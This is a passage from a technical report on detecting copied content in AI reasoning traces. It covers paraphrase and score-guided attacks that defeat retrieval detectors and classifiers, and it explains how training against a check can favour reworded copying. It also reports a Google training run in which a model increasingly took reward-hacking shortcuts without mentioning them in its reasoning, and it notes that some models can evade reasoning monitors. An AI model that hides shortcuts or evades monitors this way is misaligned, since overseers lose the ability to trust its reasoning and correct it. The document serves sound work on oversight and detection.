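This is the F1 score, counting the shared words as correct. The results below are for GPT2-XL's answers, again at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Original answers | Wording 60, order 0 | Wording 60, order 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 15.8% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 71.1% | 55.8% |
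| Retrieval with SP embeddings | 100% | 95.6% | 87.7% |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

The rewording that reduced DetectGPT's detection rate to 7.6% had little effect on BM25 retrieval. Retrieval worked almost as well on GPT-3.5, where BM25 caught 96.2% of the most heavily reworded answers. Retrieval doesn't depend on whether the text reads like machine writing, so a more fluent model is no harder to catch unless it also rewords more thoroughly than DIPPER did.

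BM25 beat embeddings here, as it did in the plagiarism search at PAN 2026. BM25 ignores word order, so moving sentences around has little effect on its scores. It might do much worse against a paraphraser that replaced nearly every word.

#### Human answers to the same questions

These results are more relevant to copying than the plagiarism results because Krishna and colleagues set the thresholds using human texts that answered the same questions as the stored machine answers. Those texts correspond to hint-free controls, so the 1% false positive rate already accounts for the resemblance that a shared question causes.

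Two larger databases show how much that resemblance matters. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's most heavily reworded answers that each version caught.

| Stored texts | BM25 | SP embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers by GPT2-XL | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| The same, plus 43,000 chatbot responses from ShareGPT | 97.5% | 84.8% |
| The same 3,000, plus 6,000 answers by OPT-13B and GPT-3.5 | 95.2% | 75.4% |

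Each text added to the database increases the chance that a human answer will resemble one of them, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%. Adding the 6,000 answers from the other two models lowered the embeddings' recall by 12.3 percentage points, while adding 43,000 responses from ShareGPT, a varied collection of chatbot conversations, lowered it by only 2.9. Answers to the same questions were therefore far more likely to cause false matches than the ShareGPT responses were.

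GPT-3.5 probably wrote most of the answers that raised the threshold. When Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-3.5's answers, adding the other two models' answers reduced the embeddings' recall only from 85.1% to 84.6%. This suggests GPT-3.5's answers resembled the human ones most closely. If good answers resemble each other more than poor ones do, correct solutions to a mathematics problem will need an even higher threshold.

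The SP threshold was already high. Of the most heavily reworded answers by GPT2-XL, 96.2% scored above 0.76, the average for human paraphrases, when compared with their originals. The search used the same encoder but flagged only 87.7% of them, so its threshold must have been above 0.76, unless the two tests trimmed the texts differently. If so, about 1% of the human answers matched a stored answer more closely than an average human paraphrase matches its original.

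Krishna and colleagues warn that detection may be hard or impossible when a task, such as translating a single sentence, allows few different outputs. A mathematics problem with one natural method also allows few different outputs.

### Short passages

Retrieval works poorly on short passages. Krishna and colleagues cut paraphrased passages to different lengths and used BM25 to search for the originals among 2 million stored texts. With 20-word passages, the search found fewer than 25% of the originals. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words.

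The odd-number hint has 24 words. An auditor who already has the hint may do better than 25%, because a short passage is far less likely to match one hint by accident than to match one of 2 million texts. But a long trace still has many chances to match by accident.

The word score also fails on this hint, because it is higher for the independent solution than for the reworded copy. The reworded copy has 20 words and shares seven with the 24-word hint, for a score of 2 × 7/(20 + 24) = 0.32. The independent solution has 24 words and shares 11, including "there", "are", "up" and "to", for a score of 2 × 11/(24 + 24) = 0.46. In texts this short, a few common words can affect the score more than the content words do.

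Like the plagiarism results, these favour comparing a trace with a full reference solution over searching it for a borrowed sentence.

Checking a trace against every solution in a large dataset produces more false matches, and how much this lowers recall depends on the material. When the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, recall for paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages based on Project Gutenberg books, but from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia.

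### Repeated paraphrasing

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested a retrieval detector against repeated paraphrasing, where DIPPER rewrites its own output several times. They used 1,000 news passages written by a small model, all stored in the detector's database, and 1,000 human passages. After one round of paraphrasing, the detector caught almost all of the machine-written passages. After five rounds, its accuracy was below about 60%. When they used whichever of the five versions of each passage was hardest to detect, accuracy was close to 50%.

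An earlier version of the paper reports a much larger drop, from 100% to 25%, and Ghosal and colleagues also report a drop of 75% after five rounds. The two versions may describe nearly the same result. If the later version's accuracy figure includes human passages, and the detector classifies 99% of those correctly, then catching 25% of the machine passages gives an accuracy of (99 + 25)/2 = 62%. Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of 50% would mean the detector caught almost none of the machine passages.

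#### Whether the meaning survived

Krishna and colleagues considered repeated rewriting as an attack but dismissed it in a footnote, because they expected it to cause "excessive semantic drift". If the meaning changes too much, the text the detector misses is no longer really a copy.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, human raters scored how well the rewritten passages preserved the content, from 1 to 5. They gave 70% of the passages a 4 or 5, including 35% that got a 5. At the fifth round of rewriting, 61% got a 4 or 5. Second, a language model answered one question about each of 200 passages. Its accuracy was 97% with the original passages and 95.5% with the rewritten ones, a difference of three questions.

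The question test can miss many factual changes, because a paraphrase can alter several facts without affecting the answer to one question. The paper's appendix includes examples of such changes. In one, surgeons remove a patient's appendix, but in the paraphrase they remove "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". In another, a charity's count of 1,099 referrals stays the same through all five rounds, but the year changes from 2014–2015 to 2015–16. Ghosal and colleagues consider it unclear whether repeated paraphrasing preserves meaning.

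Most of the rewritten passages were still recognizable versions of the originals, so the attack exposed a weakness in retrieval. But at the fifth round, raters gave 39% of the passages a 3 or lower, so some of the passages that retrieval no longer detected must have changed in content.

Such changes do more damage in mathematics, where changing "25 pairs" to "24 pairs" breaks the argument, than in a news story, where a reader may not notice a wrong year. A paraphraser that doesn't follow the mathematics would spoil many copied solutions after a few rounds. Drift is much less of an obstacle for a current reasoning model than it was for DIPPER, because the reasoning model has the problem in its prompt and can check each step as it rewords it.

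#### What a match can't show

A match between two texts doesn't show which came first. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay. The chatbot's company stores the paraphrase, and its detector then flags the student's original as machine-written. In their experiment, the detector wrongly flagged the original every time.

An auditor knows that the hint came before the trace, but both may share an older source. Krishna and colleagues point out that language models memorize some texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and that retrieval would classify these as machine-written. A model may likewise have memorized a published solution that a developer later supplies as the reference. Hint-free controls help identify such cases, because the model can reproduce a memorized solution without being shown it.

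### A limit on any check

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can separate two sources of text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. If TV is 0, both sources produce each text with the same probability, and no detector can do better than guessing. If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68.

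Krishna and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't apply to retrieval. The database contains the text that the suspect reworded, so the search can succeed even if the model writes exactly as people do. The objection is sound for a long essay, because someone else is unlikely to write the same one independently.

The theorem holds for any two sources, so one can be the traces a model writes with a certain hint and the other the traces it writes without that hint. The bound applies even to a check that reads the hint, because the hint is the same in every comparison.

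Suppose the hint changes only how often the model pairs the odd numbers. If the rate rises from 30% to 90%, TV is 0.6 and AUROC can be at most 0.92. If most models would pair them anyway and the rate rises only from 90% to 95%, TV is 0.05 and no encoder or judge can exceed an AUROC of 0.55. Real hints also affect wording and length, which raises TV, but a check that relies on those differences detects that a hint was present, not necessarily that the model copied it.

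More text can make it possible to separate two sources that differ only slightly. Ghosal and colleagues describe a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that the number of independent samples needed to separate two sources grows with 1/TV². Reducing TV from 0.6 to 0.05 multiplies the number of samples needed by about 144. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a dataset contains copying on problems where no single trace could provide enough evidence.

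### Turning a check into a penalty

DIPPER paraphrases text without knowing how a detector will score the result. An attacker who can see the scores can evade detection more often without a better paraphraser. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this on one of OpenAI's classifiers. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier detected every machine-written passage before paraphrasing and about 92% afterwards. When they made ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one with the lowest score, the classifier detected 80%.

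If the ten attempts had been independent, each with an 8% chance of escaping detection, about 57% of the passages would have escaped at least once. Only 20% did, so some passages must have been much harder to disguise than others.

Krishna and colleagues propose protecting retrieval from such attacks by limiting how often people can query it and admitting only verified users. A developer who turns a check into a training penalty can't use either measure, because training scores every trace the model writes. Training makes high-scoring traces more likely, and a reworded copy that the check misses scores as well as an original derivation. Training can therefore reinforce reworded copying even if the model has no information about the check and no goal of evading it.

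The effect on copying depends on what else the model can write. Suppose a check flags all verbatim copies and nothing else, and training makes flagged traces ten times less likely relative to the others. The table shows the effect on correct traces for two invented problems. The model can often find its own solution to the easy problem but almost never to the hard one.

| | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
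|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies | 60% | 13% | 60% | 13% |
| Reworded copies | 10% | 22% | 38% | 83% |
| Independent solutions | 30% | 65% | 2% | 4% |
| All copies | 70% | 35% | 98% | 96% |
| Recall of the check | 86% | 38% | 61% | 14% |

The flagged share falls from 60% to 13% on both problems. Copying falls by half on the easy problem and hardly at all on the hard one, but a developer who saw only the penalized check's results couldn't tell the two apart. The check's recall also falls sharply on both, so an estimate of copying that used the recall measured before training would be far too low.

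A second check not used in training could reveal the difference, if it can recognize reworded copies. Deleting flagged traces and training on the rest has a similar effect, though a weaker one if the developer does it only once. The n-gram penalties described earlier are especially easy to satisfy this way because changing a few words is enough. A cross-encoder or a language model would miss less, but training would still favour whatever it missed.

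### Google's training run

A training run at Google provides evidence of this kind of selection, although it involved shortcuts rather than copying. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

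*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

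If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were still mentioned in the reasoning at the end, but a monitor that relied on those mentions could have caught at most 64% of shortcuts, down from 89% at the start.

The 61% figure probably overstates how much the model stopped disclosing, because it is based on counting terms. Like a word list for leaked hints, the count would miss a shortcut described in other words that a careful reader would still recognize.

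Google also did a comparison run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty, and not just longer training, caused the decline in the first run. However, this compares only two runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different in another model.

Google says it avoids "training directly against our monitors" and does not use their outputs as a training signal, but does use them to find and fix weaknesses in its training environments. The statement comes from a passage of its safety report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A developer worried about copying could similarly use flagged traces to find prompts that encourage it, then change those prompts.

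A penalty on copying could also have effects that the Google run did not have. A model can use a shortcut in its solution without mentioning it in its reasoning, but a copied argument is part of the reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by rewording the argument, or by deleting the copied steps and stating only the result. Deletion would lower every similarity score in this report and produce the gaps that make copied traces poor training data.

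Models differ in how easily they could delete or reword steps in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. That loss of performance might discourage a model from deleting steps it needs. It would discourage rewording less, because rewording can keep every step.
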